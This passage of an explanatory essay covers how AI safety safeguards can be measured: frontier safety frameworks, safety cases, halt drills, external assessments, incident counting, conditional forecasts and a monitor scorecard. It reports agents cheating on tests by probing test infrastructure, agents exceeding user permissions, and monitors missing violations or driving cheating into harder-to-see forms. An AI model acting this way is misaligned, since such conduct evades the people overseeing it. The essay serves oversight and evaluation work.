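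A company can fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and it can also apply its thresholds leniently. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those leaders. Outsiders can at least compare companies' written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules of 12 companies using 65 criteria.

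A safety case uses such evidence to support a decision. For instance, an AI company might argue that a model can't escape during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

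The number of safety cases a company has written is a poor measure, because a long document can still be wrong. Testing the claims in them is more informative. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A safety case that assumed those tests had no internet connection would have had a false premise. A reviewer could have discovered this by trying to reach an outside website from the test computer.

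Some safeguards have performance figures that anyone with access can check. OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company could demonstrate this in unannounced drills. The figure doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem. AISI contained its July incident roughly an hour after discovering it, but the agents had been active for some time before the security team spotted unusual data transfers. The delay before someone gives a halt order may therefore matter more than how quickly the system carries it out.

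Outside reviewers can check claims that the public can't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. One could count how many serious problems the reviewers find and how many of those the company fixes within three months. But a reviewer who finds nothing may have examined a safe system or received too little access, so each report needs to list what the reviewers asked to see and what the company refused to show them.

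### Counting incidents

Incident counts are the measure closest to actual harm, but comparing them over time assumes that people find a stable share of the incidents that happen. This share can change quickly. Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year and people find 10 percent of them, so the count is 10. If better prevention lowers the number of incidents to 60 the next year, and better monitoring raises the share found to 50 percent, the count triples to 30 even though incidents fell by 40 percent.

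Another problem with public collections such as the AI Incident Database is that they rely largely on press reports. Journalists write about AI more than they used to, and companies tell them about some failures and not others. AI use has also grown enormously, and correcting for that would require companies to publish how many tasks their models perform.

Two teams can estimate how many incidents people miss by searching the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams know of 25, which leaves about five that neither has found. The estimate is too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to find, as they would be if a model concealed its actions well.

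A company can also plant fake incidents in its records and see how many its monitors catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their detection rate for incidents of that kind is about 80 percent. Reporting this rate each year alongside the number of real incidents detected would show whether a rise in that number came from more incidents or from better detection.

A low count of incidents means more when the search was thorough. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than a lack of reports from a company that hasn't looked, although Claude might overlook behaviour that Claude models tend to excuse. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be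 closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

The remaining option for disasters that have not happened yet is to ask forecasters. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some policy goes ahead and the probability if it doesn't. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that an AI agent causes $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028 if the United States requires companies to use a quarter of their compute for safety, and the chance if it does not. The difference between the two estimates looks like the effect of the policy.

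It may not be, because governments are more likely to act when danger is already obvious. In the invented example below, the policy cuts the risk by 40 percent in one possible future and by 50 percent in the other.

| | AI looks dangerous | AI looks fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the government adopts the policy | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster with the policy | 12% | 1% |
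| Risk of disaster without it | 20% | 2% |

A forecaster who knows all these numbers will put the risk at 9.5 percent if the government adopts the policy and 3.6 percent if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, because adoption is evidence that the dangerous future has arrived. Adopting the policy in both futures would lower the overall risk from 7.4 to 4.3 percent, but someone who took the difference between the two forecasts as the policy's effect would conclude that it nearly triples the risk.

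Forecasters can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each possible future. Where possible, a lottery would be better. For example, a regulator with enough staff to inspect 20 of 40 companies could choose the 20 at random, so that the inspected companies would be no more dangerous on average than the rest. Forecasters could then predict the incident rate in each group.

The lottery also lets us score both forecasts within a year or two, because there are 20 companies in each group. With a national policy, only one of the two conditions ever occurs, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Forecasters who do well on questions like the lottery's would deserve somewhat more trust on policies that no one can test.

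### A scorecard for one safeguard

Researchers can combine the more reliable of these methods in a single trial, as long as they decide what would count as failure before they see the results. A single average isn't enough. In Kouremetis's study, telling agents not to cheat and warning them of the consequences cut cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent of runs. But cheating rose in four of the 22 models, and the agents that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure. With only 23 tasks per model, some of the increases could be due to chance. The change of method is more worrying, because a safeguard can look better than it is if it pushes agents to cheat in ways that are harder to see.

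In an invented example, a company tests a monitor that blocks an agent's commands when they go beyond what the user has allowed. The company takes 2,000 tasks from its employees' ordinary work, which give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested, and turns the monitor on for a random half.

| Part of the scorecard | What the company decides beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Share of runs without the monitor in which the agent breaks the rules | 60 of 1,000 |
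| Comparison | The same model and kinds of task, with the monitor on | 1,000 runs |
| Outcome | Rule-breaking must fall by at least half | 20 of 1,000 |
| Side effect on capability | Honest completion of tasks may fall by no more than 5 points | 70% to 68% |
| Check for missed cases | People read 500 runs from each group that the detector marked as clean | 2 broke the rules without the monitor, 10 with it |
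| Failure | Either limit is broken after correcting for missed cases | See below |

Before the correction, the monitor seems to have cut rule-breaking by two-thirds. Human readers found violations in 0.4 percent of the supposedly clean runs without the monitor and in 2 percent of those with it. At these rates, the full set of supposedly clean runs would contain about four violations without the monitor and 20 with it. Adding these gives corrected totals of 64 and 40, a fall of 38 percent, so the monitor fails the company's test.

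The company might still keep the monitor, since a fall of 38 percent is worth having if the monitor is cheap, but it could not honestly report a fall of two-thirds. It would also need more data on the side effect. With 1,000 runs in each group, a measured loss of 2 points in honest completion could be a true loss of 6 points or no loss. With 4,000 runs per group, the margin of error would shrink to about 2 points either way, enough to show whether the monitor stays within the 5-point limit.
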